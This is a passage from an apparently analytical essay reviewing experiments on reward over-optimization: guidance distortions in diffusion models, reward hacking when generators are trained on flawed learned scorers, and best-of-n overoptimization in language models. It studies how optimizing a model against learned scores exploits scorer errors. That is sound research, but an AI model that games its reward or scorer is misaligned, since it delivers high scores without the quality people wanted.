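λₜ = λ / (1 + 2λv)

In the worked example, λₜ is 1/3 at the start, 1/2 halfway through and 1 at the end, and the final distribution is exactly the tilted one. Nobody knows v for a real image generator, so Dandapanthula and Boffi tune the variance in the formula by hand.

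They tried damping on FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image generator with 12 billion parameters. One of their rewards was "blueness", the average blue value of an image minus its average red and green values. Undamped guidance turned a candlelit picture of an artist into an almost uniform blue image in which the artist or the candles had disappeared. With damping, and with the nominal weight raised from 50 to 100, the picture was still very blue, but the artist was visible and the candlelight was warm. Blueness is a crude measure of what people want from a picture, but both runs used the same reward, so the damage came from the sampling method.

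Results were similar with the learned preference model ImageReward. One prompt asked for an archaeologist brushing paper talismans, and the brush appeared only in the damped images. Another asked for a picture split between a miner underground and a family dinner above. Undamped guidance produced a single dramatic mining scene, and damping restored the split. These comparisons show only four images for each method, so they illustrate the effect rather than measure it.

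Damping weakens the early pushes, so a picture may look less over-optimized only because it was optimized less. A fair test of the scorer therefore has to compare scores as well as pictures. If the damage disappears and the score is equal or higher, then reaching that score did not require the damage. If the score also falls, damping may just have had the same effect as lowering the guidance weight.

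In one experiment, Dandapanthula and Boffi measured the scorer's own ratings with and without guidance. The prompt asked for a desert diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE DINER". The scorer was a vision-language model, a program that answers questions about images, and its score was the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether the word ECLIPSE was clearly readable. Over 20 images per method, the average score was 0.78 with no reward guidance, 0.63 with undamped guidance and 0.83 with damped guidance at the same nominal weight. The fall from 0.78 to 0.63 is only slightly larger than sampling error would explain, but the gap between 0.63 and 0.83 is clearer. Damping both removed damage and raised the score. Undamped guidance did badly even at raising the score it was meant to optimize, so the damage is hard to describe as the result of exploiting the scorer's mistakes.

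A scorer can pass this test and still make errors. ImageReward may have rated the single mining scene above a correct split picture. If so, damping helped by keeping the sampler away from that mistake, and the damage required both a flawed scorer and an aggressive sampler. Even then, a scorer with this kind of flaw would be usable with a better sampler, at least at that weight.

### Why classifier-free guidance misses its target

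Damping does not carry over directly to classifier-free guidance, because guidance does not estimate a future reward from a few guesses. Its flaw is the order in which it adds noise and applies the tilt. To sample from a tilted distribution, a diffusion sampler needs the score function of that distribution after noise has been added to it. Classifier-free guidance instead adds noise to the conditional and unconditional distributions and then applies the tilt, which gives a different score function at every noise level above zero.

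Bradley and Nakkiran showed how much the sampling method can matter, using two Gaussians with exact score functions. The unconditional distribution has variance 2 and the class has variance 1, both with mean 0. At a guidance weight of 5, the exact tilt has a variance of 0.33. Standard samplers that add fresh noise at each step, known as DDPM, produce a variance of 0.22, while deterministic ones, known as DDIM, produce 0.06. The two kinds of sampler give identical distributions without extra guidance, but at this weight their variances differ by a factor of more than three, even though the example has no learned network that could introduce errors.

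Guidance also shifts the mean of the samples. *Emergence of Distortions in High-Dimensional Guided Diffusion Models* (Ventura, Achilli and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas that cover the same example with the class mean moved to 1. At a weight of 5, the formulas give a mean of 1.94 for the DDPM samples. The exact tilt would give 1.67, which is already well outside the middle of the class. So part of the apparent exaggeration is the correct result of the tilt, and the sampler adds more.

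*Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (Moufad, Ghorbel and colleagues, 2025) identifies the term the sampler leaves out as the gradient of a Rényi divergence, a relative of KL divergence. The divergence is between two distributions of finished images that could come from the current noisy image, one given the prompt and one without it. The term pushes samples apart, which keeps them from crowding into the most probable region. It matters at high and medium noise levels and shrinks towards zero as the noise disappears.

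The proposed repair uses classifier-free guidance only where the missing term is small. It first generates an image with little or no extra guidance, which settles the composition while variety is still high. It then adds a modest amount of noise to the finished image, removes that noise with guidance on, and repeats these two steps once. On ImageNet, with the same large generator and each method at its best settings, this lowered FID from 1.81 to 1.48. Precision rose from 0.67 to 0.70 and recall from 0.65 to 0.68, so both quality and variety improved. Applying ordinary guidance only at middle noise levels did about as well, with an FID of 1.50. Another modified sampler, CFG++, worsened FID to 2.30.

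This is a clean test because the networks never changed, but it covers only mild damage. The guidance weights in these runs were around 2, far below those that produce garish pictures, so the result shows that the sampler causes some avoidable loss of variety and quality even at sensible weights.

### Whether the distortion survives in high dimensions

Results from examples with one or two numbers may not carry over to images, which have hundreds of thousands. In *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance*, Lehman Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025) applied guidance to a mixture of two Gaussian clusters, using exact score functions. In 2 dimensions, the guided samples overshot the cluster's mean and had too little variance. In 200 dimensions, both effects practically disappeared, even at a guidance weight of 16.

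The reason is that in high dimensions the clusters are far apart, so the sample's class is determined early. At first the sample is so noisy that it could end up in either cluster, and guidance pushes it towards the one requested. Once the class is certain, the predictions with and without the condition are the same. Guidance multiplies the difference between those predictions, so it no longer has any effect, whatever its weight. The remaining steps are ordinary generation, which has time to undo the earlier push.

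Ventura and colleagues found that whether the distortion vanishes in high dimensions depends on the number of classes. If that number grows more slowly than exponentially with the dimension, the distortion vanishes, as Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues found for two classes. If it grows exponentially, there are so many other classes that some remain close to the noisy sample until late in generation, or until the end. The two predictions then continue to differ, so guidance keeps altering the sample, and the final samples have a shifted mean and too little variance. A growth rate of exp(0.1d), for example, gives about 500 million classes in 200 dimensions. Distortion also occurs in any dimension when the condition varies continuously, as in the Gaussian example with the shifted mean.

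Text prompts seem closer to the exponential case than to the two-cluster case. A prompt can specify the animal, its colour, the setting, the lighting and the style, and each added detail multiplies the number of possible conditions. Ventura and colleagues suggest that text-to-image generators may come close to the exponential case. When they generated 20 images for each of 50 prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a measure of how many independent ways the images varied fell steadily as the guidance weight rose.

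Their theory uses exact score functions throughout, so errors in a learned scorer cannot cause the loss of variety it describes. They also propose a schedule that starts with strong guidance and ends with a guidance weight below 1, which reverses the push and spreads the samples out again. In their equations, this schedule keeps the classes distinct and restores the lost variance, but they have not yet tried it on trained networks.

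Metzer and colleagues compared real generators with the limit set by exact tilting. For ten ImageNet classes, the ordinary sampler needed more divergence than the limit requires to reach a given gain. The gain that guidance could achieve also varied widely by class. A little divergence produced a large gain for goldfish, but even a large divergence produced little for coral reefs, where the extra guidance mostly added more coral to the pictures. Consistent with the first premise, turning up the weight does raise the implicit classifier's score, but the sampler does so inefficiently, and some of the change in the pictures doesn't contribute to the gain.

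### Where the garish colours come from

Saturated colour is the best-known effect of strong guidance, and its explanation is mostly arithmetical. Saharia, Chan and colleagues, who built Google's Imagen, gave an early version of this explanation in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022). Imagen's training images have pixel values between −1 and 1, but at high guidance weights the predicted finished image goes outside that range. The sampler uses this prediction to make the next noisy image, so the network receives an input unlike those it was trained on, and the error can grow with each step.

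One repair is to clip every predicted value to the allowed range, −1 to 1, at each step. This stops the values from growing as sampling proceeds, but it leaves the colours saturated, because every value beyond a limit is set to that limit. Imagen used a gentler method called dynamic thresholding. At each step, the program finds a threshold s at or above the absolute values of nearly all the pixels. If s is more than 1, it clips the pixels to the range from −s to s and divides them all by s. For pixels with predicted values of 1.5, 1.2 and 0.3, plain clipping gives 1, 1 and 0.3, which erases the difference between the two bright pixels. Dynamic thresholding with s = 1.5 gives 1, 0.8 and 0.2, which preserves it. Saharia and colleagues found that this made images at high guidance weights much more realistic and matched them better to their prompts.

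Many later generators apply guidance to a compressed code for the image instead of its pixels, and the code has no fixed limits to clip to. Sadat and colleagues found a repair that doesn't need such limits. They split the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt into a part parallel to the prediction with the prompt and a part at right angles to it. The parallel part makes the existing image more extreme, like turning up the contrast, and the other part changes what is in the image. Their method shrinks or drops the parallel part.

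In a two-pixel image, the predicted values might be (0.8, −0.6) with the prompt and (0.7, −0.6) without it, a difference of (0.1, 0). At a weight of 6, ordinary guidance adds five times that difference to the conditional prediction and gets (1.3, −0.6), which is out of range. The part of the difference at right angles to (0.8, −0.6) is (0.036, 0.048). Adding five times that part instead, with the same weight and the same network outputs, gives (0.98, −0.36), which is within range.

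Song and Lai traced the problem to the low-frequency part of the image, meaning its broad areas of colour and brightness rather than its edges and texture. They found that guidance keeps adding redundant information to this part over many steps. Their method compares the low-frequency part from one step to the next and weakens guidance where redundant information builds up. This reduced oversaturation in several generators, again without retraining them.

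A defender of the second premise could reasonably reply that the implicit classifier may give higher probabilities to garish pictures, and that these repairs may just keep the sampler from producing them. Removing the parallel part should then make guidance worse at raising the implicit classifier's score. Metzer and colleagues compared Sadat and colleagues' projection method with ordinary guidance on two sizes of FLUX.2, using the prompt "a photo of a zebra". For the same divergence, projection raised the score more. On simpler generators the two methods performed about equally. So removing the parallel part did not reduce the gain in score, at least for this prompt, which suggests that the part of the push that inflates contrast did little to make pictures match the prompt. Metzer and colleagues did not measure colour in this comparison, so the link to saturation rests on Sadat and colleagues'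 results.

### Which kinds of damage a better sampler removes

Putting these experiments side by side shows how differently the various kinds of damage respond when only the sampler changes:

| Damage | Change to the sampler | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oversaturated colour | Dynamic thresholding or projection | Much reduced at the same weight |
| Missing subjects under reward guidance | Reward damping (Dandapanthula and Boffi) | Subjects return in the example images |
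| Overshoot in the Gaussian example | Reward damping | Removed exactly |
| Lost variety | Guidance only at low or middle noise levels (Moufad and colleagues) | Partly restored |

Lost variety is the clearest case of damage that a better sampler cannot fully fix. Part of the loss comes from the tilt and would remain even if both the sampler and the scorer were perfect, so that part is not evidence of scorer errors. Getting more variety requires a lower guidance weight or a different target.

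Errors in the networks are harder to attribute to either the scorer or the sampling method. Classifier-free guidance computes w times the conditional prediction minus w − 1 times the unconditional one, so it multiplies the errors in both. If the conditional prediction is too high by 0.01 and the unconditional one is too low by 0.01, the combined error at a weight of 10 is 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19. If both are too high by 0.01, the errors nearly cancel and leave 0.01. Strong guidance therefore amplifies the error in the difference between the predictions, and that difference is the implicit classifier. A scorer's errors can damage samples this way, and a more careful sampler using the same networks would still follow those errors.

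According to *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025), an earlier theoretical analysis by Chidambaram and colleagues found that even a small error in the score function can push samples far outside the range of real data when the guidance weight is high enough. That analysis used one-dimensional data with two classes. It also found that strong guidance pushes samples to the edge of their class, but *Angle Domain Guidance* shows that in higher dimensions this happens only to what it calls surface classes, a group that includes both classes in the one-dimensional case.

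It is harder to establish how much of the damage to real pictures comes from this source. Finding out would require one run at a high guidance weight with a corrected sampler and another at the same weight with better-trained networks. Autoguidance, which guides with a weaker version of the generator, is a related experiment, but it changes both the implicit classifier and the sampler's path, so it cannot show which caused the damage.

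The most familiar evidence therefore gives little support to the second premise. Fixing the sampler usually reduces the garish colours in over-guided pictures, so those colours would be poor evidence about learned values even if learned values were very fragile. Reward guidance with a learned preference model is more likely to reveal scorer errors, since some of these models give higher scores to more saturated images. With such a model, a better sampler would produce garish colours more reliably.

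## Experiments in which the learned scorer is shown to be at fault

A preference model that gives saturated pictures high scores does no damage until somebody optimizes those scores. To show that the scorer then made the pictures worse, a study has to find that the learned score rose while an independent judge, one that nobody optimized against, rated the pictures lower. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang et al., 2026) defines reward hacking in the same way, with people as the judge. If both ratings fall, the optimizer has failed to raise the learned score, as undamped guidance did with the neon sign, and the scorer may not be at fault.

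Human judges are slow and expensive, so many studies use a second learned scorer instead. The result can then depend on which scorer they pick. Ba and colleagues trained an image generator to raise its CLIP score and nothing else, and tracked three other scorers that played no part in the training. The table gives the change in each score since the start:

| Training steps | CLIP | ICT | HPS | HP |
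|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 200 | +3.40% | +0.26% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
| 300 | +6.56% | +4.45% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | +6.16% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

This is scorer exploitation if judged by HPS or HP, but a success if judged by ICT. ICT also predicts human preferences well, scoring the preferred image higher about 88% of the time, the same as HP, compared with 73% for HPS and 60% for CLIP. Ba and colleagues group ICT with CLIP as a measure of how well a picture fits its text, so the pictures most likely followed their prompts more closely but looked worse.

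Averages can also hide damage to individual images. Ba and colleagues therefore count the share of images that improve on every scorer at once. Their training method, which they designed to avoid exploitation, improved only 17% of images on all four scorers.

### Preference models and the guidance weight

Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Guidance Matters* that popular preference models mostly give over-guided pictures higher scores. They used HPS v2, a version of CLIP retrained on people's choices between images, to score four Stable Diffusion XL pictures of an astronaut riding a horse. The score rose from 31.45 at a guidance weight of 5.5 to 32.23 at 10, 32.57 at 15 and 32.60 at 20, even though quality had begun to decline.

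Average scores over 100 prompts are bumpier:

| Guidance weight | HPS v2 | ImageReward | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 28.51 | 0.85 | 22.50 | 6.11 |
| 8.9 | 29.05 | 0.99 | 22.64 | 6.10 |
| 13.5 | 28.80 | 0.91 | 22.40 | 6.00 |
| 15.1 | 29.30 | 1.03 | 22.61 | 5.99 |

HPS v2 and ImageReward scored images at every higher guidance weight above those at 5.5, though the scores did not rise steadily. The aesthetic score, which comes from a model that sees the image but not the prompt, fell with each increase in weight. PickScore, another preference model, showed no clear trend. Xie and colleagues describe it inconsistently, exempting it from the pattern in one place and calling it "largely affected" in another.

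These ImageReward results seem to conflict with Jiang and Ma's sweep, in which ImageReward peaked at a weight of about 7 and was clearly lower at 15. But Jiang and Ma used 8 steps per image, while Xie and colleagues used 50. Taking too few steps breaks up objects, so a plausible explanation is that ImageReward gives lower scores to images with broken objects but not to those with excess colour.

A test by Xie and colleagues, who changed only the saturation of 20 real photographs, supports the part about colour. HPS v2 and ImageReward each gave significantly higher scores to more saturated versions of 14 of the photographs. The test used no generator, so neither the sampler nor a better match to the prompt can explain the result.

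The bias matters because researchers use these scores to compare guidance methods. Xie and colleagues suspected that some new methods scored higher because they raised the guidance weight without appearing to, so they calculated an effective weight for each. Suppose the predictions with and without the prompt differ by (0.1, 0), and a new method moves the prediction without the prompt by (0.8, 0.3). The movement along the direction of ordinary guidance is 0.8, which is eight times the difference, so the effective weight is 8. The remaining (0, 0.3) is the method's own contribution.

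To demonstrate the problem, they built a method to win on scores without improving the images. It blanks out a random half of the prompt and also pushes the picture away from what the generator predicts for that damaged prompt. They searched for the settings with the highest win rate on HPS v2. On three sets of prompts, HPS v2 preferred the method's pictures to those from ordinary guidance at a weight of 5.5 in 62%, 67% and 67% of cases. This advantage came from the method's higher effective weight, which was about 8.3. Against ordinary guidance at the same effective weight, its win rates fell to 48%, 50% and 47%.

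Z-Sampling, which repeatedly removes noise and puts some back, did pass this check, winning between 68% and 74% of the HPS v2 comparisons at matched weights. The result for Sadat and colleagues' projection method, which reduces oversaturation, is harder to interpret. The method scored higher than ordinary guidance on HPS v2 for only about 20% of prompts, and Xie and colleagues think the scorers were penalizing its more natural colours. But on the 100-prompt set its average HPS v2 score was slightly higher than that of ordinary guidance, 28.70 against 28.51, which is hard to reconcile with losing about 80% of the comparisons.

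Xie and colleagues show a bias in the scorers more convincingly than they show exploitation. They judged quality by eye, by the aesthetic score and by FID, and did not collect human ratings. On a set of 30,000 captions, FID was worse at weights of 9.0 (16.1) and 10.8 (14.2) than at 5.5 (13.6), but FID also penalizes lost variety. Some of the rise in preference scores reflected better images. The score on GenEval, which tests whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, was 56% at a weight of 5.5 and 60% at 14.1. People also tend to like vivid colours, which is probably how the preference models acquired the bias.

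HPS v2 did not steer these pictures, so its bias can explain why the garish colours did not lower the score, but not why they appeared. The bias could still do harm indirectly if an engineer chose the guidance weight that gave the highest HPS v2 score.

### Training a generator on a learned score

Reinforcement learning trains the generator to raise the scorer's ratings. The generator produces a batch of images, the scorer rates them, and training makes images like the high-scoring ones more probable. This is a stronger optimizer than guidance, which changes the steps of one generation but not the network itself. Hundreds or thousands of rounds of training can move the whole generator far from its prior.

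In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, which generates a picture piece by piece instead of by removing noise. They trained it for about 3,000 steps with each of several scorers: HPS, an object detector called Grounding DINO, and ORM, a vision-language model that judges whether a picture matches its prompt. They also tried combining HPS with the detector.

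Training on HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores, while measures of composition and prompt match fell. The scores in that run collapsed soon after 1,200 steps. Training on the detector or on ORM did the reverse, raising their own scores and lowering the preference and aesthetic scores. All the runs produced structural errors, such as misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

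To find out whether the scorers could detect such errors, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images with human labels. Each pair had one clean image and one with artifacts. A scorer was right if it gave the clean image the higher score:

| Scorer | Right | Tied | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
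| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

Random guessing would get about 101 pairs right, give or take 7, so HPS did no better than chance and the aesthetic score did worse. HPS v2 is reasonably accurate on more ordinary pairs, picking the image that people preferred 70% of the time on average across four test sets (Liu, Yang and colleagues, *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, 2026). The detector and ORM gave both images the same score in most of Hong and colleagues' pairs, so training the generator on either one did little to penalize these errors.

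Hong and colleagues built a scorer, ArtifactReward, from about 200 example images to catch artifacts. Adding it to the training changed the scorer but not the generator or the training method, so the experiment can test the second premise. Realism, measured on a separate benchmark called WISE, rose from 0.45 to 0.58 in the HPS run, from 0.41 to 0.56 in the detector run and from 0.48 to 0.56 in the ORM run. Since a better scorer removed some of the damage, errors in the original scorers must have been part of the cause.

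Before any of this training, however, Janus-Pro's realism on WISE was only 0.36. By this measure, training on the flawed scorers made its pictures more realistic overall, even as it introduced errors that a better scorer would have discouraged. The flawed scorers were therefore still worth using, at least for a while.

Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, observed similar damage in diffusion models. They switched off classifier-free guidance throughout, so it cannot have caused the damage. Generators trained on human-preference scorers settled into a few recurring styles, colours and layouts. Training on GenEval did more harm. It raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.20 to 0.98, but the pictures often showed the right objects with little or no background.

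This can happen without any scoring error, because GenEval doesn't score the background. The failure is more like Yudkowsky's example of a mind that lacks boredom than like a scorer that misjudges what it measures. Carlsmith objected that an optimizer needs a reason to disturb what its objective omits. There may be a reason here, since a plain background could make objects easier to detect, but Liang and colleagues did not test this.

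When Liang and colleagues trained on HPS and GenEval together, the backgrounds came back and the shortcuts took longer to appear. They recommend stopping early because the shortcuts could still take over with enough training.

The length of a run can therefore determine what a study finds. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on their own learned scorer for 150 steps, with PickScore as an independent check, and both scores rose. Longer runs produced images with objects that did not belong and a drift in style.

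### Searching for noise that scores well

Another way to optimize a score is to leave the generator unchanged and search for better noise. A program generates an image, computes how small changes to the noise would affect the image's score, adjusts the noise and generates the image again. Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, repeated this 50 times per image. They compared an existing method, DNO, with their own, MIRA, which adds a penalty for moving away from the images the generator would normally produce.

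When the prompt was for a fly and the target was a high aesthetic score, DNO produced a high-scoring image with no fly in it. Zhai and colleagues showed pairs of images to 100 people. On animal prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5, people preferred MIRA's image to DNO's in 80% of comparisons, even though MIRA's average aesthetic scores were lower. The preference was much weaker on Stable Diffusion XL with HPS v2 as the target, where people preferred MIRA's image 56% of the time.

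Lower scores for the better pictures suggest a fault in the scorer. Unlike reward damping on the neon sign, MIRA improved the pictures by giving up some of the score. But people compared two kinds of optimized image, so we don't know whether they would have liked DNO's images less than unoptimized ones.

Zhai and colleagues also compared MIRA with best-of-N sampling, which generates N ordinary images and keeps the one with the highest score. GPT-4o was the judge this time. On the animal prompts, it preferred MIRA to DNO 80% of the time and preferred it to best-of-50 sampling 62% of the time. This suggests DNO's images were worse than the highest-scoring of 50 ordinary samples, although DNO can reach high-scoring images that would almost never turn up among 50.

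Other tests in the same paper are weaker evidence about learned scorers. DNO made almost black pictures when the target was darkness and nearly blank ones when it was a small file size. Those targets are simple formulas, and the pictures satisfied them, so these tests show the effect of optimizing the wrong target, not of a learned scorer making mistakes.

### What a KL penalty does

A common defence is to subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the average score during training, which penalises the generator for moving away from its prior. Liang and colleagues found that this slowed the rise in score. But when they compared runs with and without the penalty at similar scores, the pictures showed similar kinds of damage, so the penalty had delayed the exploitation without preventing it. They report this result only in words, without measuring the damage.

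The mathematics of the KL penalty gives a reason to expect this. The ideal result of training with the penalty is the tilted distribution. The penalty measures how unusual the pictures are under the prior, not whether their scores are accurate. Suppose that 1 in 20 ordinary samples has very bright colours, 1 in 1,000 follows a difficult prompt correctly, and the scorer gives the same bonus for either. Producing only bright pictures incurs a penalty of ln 20, or 3.0 nats, while producing only correct ones incurs ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, so the penalty favours bright colours.

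A KL penalty would help in the opposite case, where exploits are rarer under the prior than real improvements. That may be why other researchers report better results. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) describes an adaptive KL penalty that reduced one symptom of exploitation, blank white backgrounds, while scores stayed high. The paper also reports results for Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with PickScore as the only training target. Training raised PickScore from 22.34 to 23.41 without a KL penalty and to 23.31 with one. ImageReward, which was not a target, rose from 0.87 to 1.24 without the penalty and to 1.28 with it. The penalty therefore reduced the gain in PickScore by about a tenth and slightly increased the gain on the independent scorer.

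*GARDO* (2025) describes Flow-GRPO losing image quality when it was trained to maximize how well software could read the text in a picture. An ordinary KL penalty against this usually slows learning, and the paper argues that it holds the generator close to a prior that was not very good to begin with. *GARDO* instead varies the penalty according to how uncertain the score is, so that training can still move towards unusual pictures that deserve their scores.

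### Over-optimization in text

Stiennon and colleagues had measured the same pattern earlier in language models. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), they trained a model to write summaries that a learned scorer rated highly, then asked people to compare the results. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more, people rated the summaries lower than the scorer predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries.

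Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the shape of this curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large learned scorer as the "gold" judge and trained smaller scorers to imitate it. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score closely followed

d · (α − β · d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gold score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, while the smaller scorer's own score goes on rising. In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, which agrees with what Liang and colleagues later saw in images.

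Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare taking the highest-scoring of many answers to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item most. Choosing by score similarly favours answers the scorer overrates. They use the term "hacking threshold" for the point where true quality starts to fall.

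A small example shows how few errors this requires. Suppose a scorer's ratings of a model's ordinary answers are spread evenly from 0 to 1. True quality equals the rating up to 0.99, but answers with higher ratings are worthless. Under best-of-n sampling, average quality is

n/(n + 1) · 0.99ⁿ⁺¹

This is 0.49 for a single answer, 0.81 for the best of 10, 0.36 for the best of 100 and 0.006 for the best of 512. The scorer rates 99% of ordinary answers correctly, but the answer it picks from 512 is almost always worthless. An exact tilt would also put about 10% of its samples in the worthless range at λ = 10 and 63% at λ = 100, even with no sampler error.

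Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, as n grows, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. This holds if quality, plotted against the score, turns at most once, as in this example, but not for every scorer. If answers with middling scores were good, those above them bad and the top 0.01% good again, quality could rise, fall and rise again with n. The theorem also allows quality to improve steadily, so a fall is not inevitable.

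A recent experiment found large falls with an exact judge. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small Llama model write up to 512 answers to each reasoning question, and used a learned scorer to choose one. They then checked whether the chosen answer was correct. They also tried ignoring the scorer's rating and choosing the most typical answer. To measure typicality, they trained a small network to reproduce the scorer's internal representation of ordinary answers, and treated a large error as a sign that an answer was unusual. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

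| Test | Scorer, at its best N | Scorer, N = 512 | Typicality alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 22.1 |

On all three tests, choosing the most typical of 512 answers did better than the scorer at any N. The scorer still had some useful information about arithmetic, since combining it with typicality raised the GSM8K result at N = 512 to 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, the same combination lowered the result to 11.0%, half of what typicality achieved alone.

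The sampling method is unlikely to have caused these failures, because every candidate was an ordinary answer from the model and the scorer only chose between them. The optimization was also fairly mild, since the best of 512 samples has a KL divergence of ln 512 − 511/512, or about 5.2 nats. But the scorer was a general one trained on conversations, and larger or more specialized scorers might do better, so the test does not establish that scorers in general fail this badly.

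### How far the second premise holds

Experiments with best-of-N sampling, noise search and reinforcement learning give good evidence that errors in a learned scorer can damage the output. For images, Hong and colleagues' experiment is the most direct, because changing the scorer reduced the damage. But the second premise was about damage under guidance, and these methods are not guidance.

For classifier-free guidance, the premise that the learned scorer is at fault is still mostly unsupported, because nobody has measured how much of the damage comes from errors in the implicit classifier. Ho and Salimans's ImageNet sweep cannot settle this, since either these errors or lost variety could explain its worsening FID. None of these experiments tested classifier guidance.

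Reward guidance provides the closest evidence for the argument about optimizing learned values. An exact tilt towards a flawed scorer would favour the scorer's mistakes as the guidance weight increases, but damage at a high weight could also come from the sampler, as Dandapanthula and Boffi showed.

Some experiments do not show the scorer to be at fault. *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (2026) tested reward guidance at several strengths, with 10 to 40 steps per image. The target scores generally rose with strength. Two non-target measures of image quality, CLIP-IQA and MUSIQ, stayed above their values under classifier-free guidance alone and levelled off at higher strengths. By those measures, there was no exploitation in the range tested. But both measures are themselves learned and could miss the damage. MANIQA, another learned measure of image quality, scored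 the flawed image higher in 122 of Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs.

Liang and colleagues also tried reward guidance, using a network they had trained to predict the final score from a noisy image. The guidance raised HPS v2.1, but they reported only the scores they were optimizing, so the test could not have detected exploitation.

The second premise is therefore plausible for strong reward guidance, but these experiments do not establish it. A decisive test would guide a generator towards HPS v2 or ImageReward with a corrected sampler, raise the guidance weight in stages and ask people to rate the pictures at each stage. If the learned score kept rising while people's ratings fell, and a better scorer reduced that drop at the same weight, the original scorer would be at fault.

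## How much the simplicity of the scorers explains

The scorers that damaged pictures in these experiments were crude compared with anything that could judge plans for a society. This is a reason to doubt the third premise, that learned values would have comparable errors. The objection is that image scorers are "low-dimensional" and good learned values would not be.

A scorer can be simple in three ways. It may output only one number or label. Its training may have taught it only to tell categories apart, which leaves it with little information about what is realistic. Or it may be a small network or have learned from a narrow set of examples. A better scorer could escape some of these limits but not others, so it matters which one causes the scorer to give bad inputs high scores.

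### A scorer that reads two features

Suppose that 1,000 numbers describe a picture. Two of them, x₁ and x₂, measure the ears and the snout, and the other 998 cover everything else, such as lighting, fur and legs. Every picture shows a dog or a cat, in equal numbers. In pictures of dogs, x₁ and x₂ each follow a bell curve with mean 1 and variance 1, and in pictures of cats the mean is −1. The other 998 features have the same distribution for both animals and vary independently of the first two. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a picture shows a dog are

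2(x₁ + x₂)

The other 998 features cancel out, so no classifier can be more accurate than one that follows this formula, even by using more of the picture.

A typical dog at (1, 1) gets log-odds of 4, or a 98% probability of being a dog. A picture at (10, 10) gets log-odds of 40, or near certainty, although such pictures are about 10³⁵ times rarer among dogs than typical ones. The classifier is right that if the picture must show a dog or a cat, it is almost certainly a dog, but nobody trained it to recognise pictures of neither. The 998 ignored features leave even more room for bad pictures. If a picture looks real only when each ignored feature falls in the right half of its range, then only about one in 10³⁰⁰ of the possible pictures with a typical dog's ears and snout looks real, but every picture with those ears and snout scores 98%.

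Real classifiers have the same limitation. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, point out that training teaches a classifier to tell classes of objects apart, but not necessarily to tell objects from arbitrary non-objects. Researchers have found "fooling images" that a classifier labels with high confidence even though people cannot recognise them as anything.

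Having a single output also adds to the problem, because any scorer that reduces 1,000 numbers to one has to give many different pictures the same score. For example, a picture at (10, −8) gets the same score as the typical dog at (1, 1), since both pairs add up to 2.

A small or narrowly trained scorer may also ignore features that matter to its users. Suppose users want dogs with four legs, and dogs in the training pictures that have four legs nearly always have a high x₁ too. A small network can do well using x₁ alone. An optimizer that raises x₁ without fixing the legs will then get high scores for three-legged dogs. Narrow training was a large part of the problem with Hong and colleagues' object detector, since about 200 examples were enough to build a scorer that detected most deformities.

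### What the prior adds to a simple scorer

High scores for bad pictures do no harm unless an optimizer finds those pictures. If a program starts from random noise and raises x₁ + x₂, the other 998 features remain noise, and the result is static with a trace of ears and snout. Under an exact tilt, those 998 features keep their distribution from the generator's prior, so the picture has ordinary lighting, fur and legs even though the classifier doesn't score them.

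The tilt can still push x₁ and x₂ themselves too far, and how far depends on the form of the score. Classifier guidance uses the logarithm of the probability, which cannot exceed zero. Once the classifier assigns a probability of 98%, the score can barely rise further, so raising the guidance weight from 1 to 10 moves the most probable picture only from (1, 1) to about (1.17, 1.17). If the engineer uses the log-odds as the reward instead, the score has no upper limit, and a weight of 10 moves the most probable picture to (21, 21).

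The two scores rank every pair of pictures in the same order, so neither scorer contains more information about dogs than the other. In this example, a mild exaggeration becomes an absurd one because of how the engineer wrote down the score. Simplicity alone therefore predicts damage poorly, at least when a good prior also shapes the pictures.

### Utility functions also output one number

Learned values would have a single output, as image scorers do. In decision theory, a utility function gives each outcome one number so that an agent can compare any two outcomes. A flawless utility function would give many outcomes the same number, but only if they were equally good, so a scorer with one output can be perfect. For learned values to make fewer errors than image scorers, they would have to differ in what they learn to judge, their size, or their training data.

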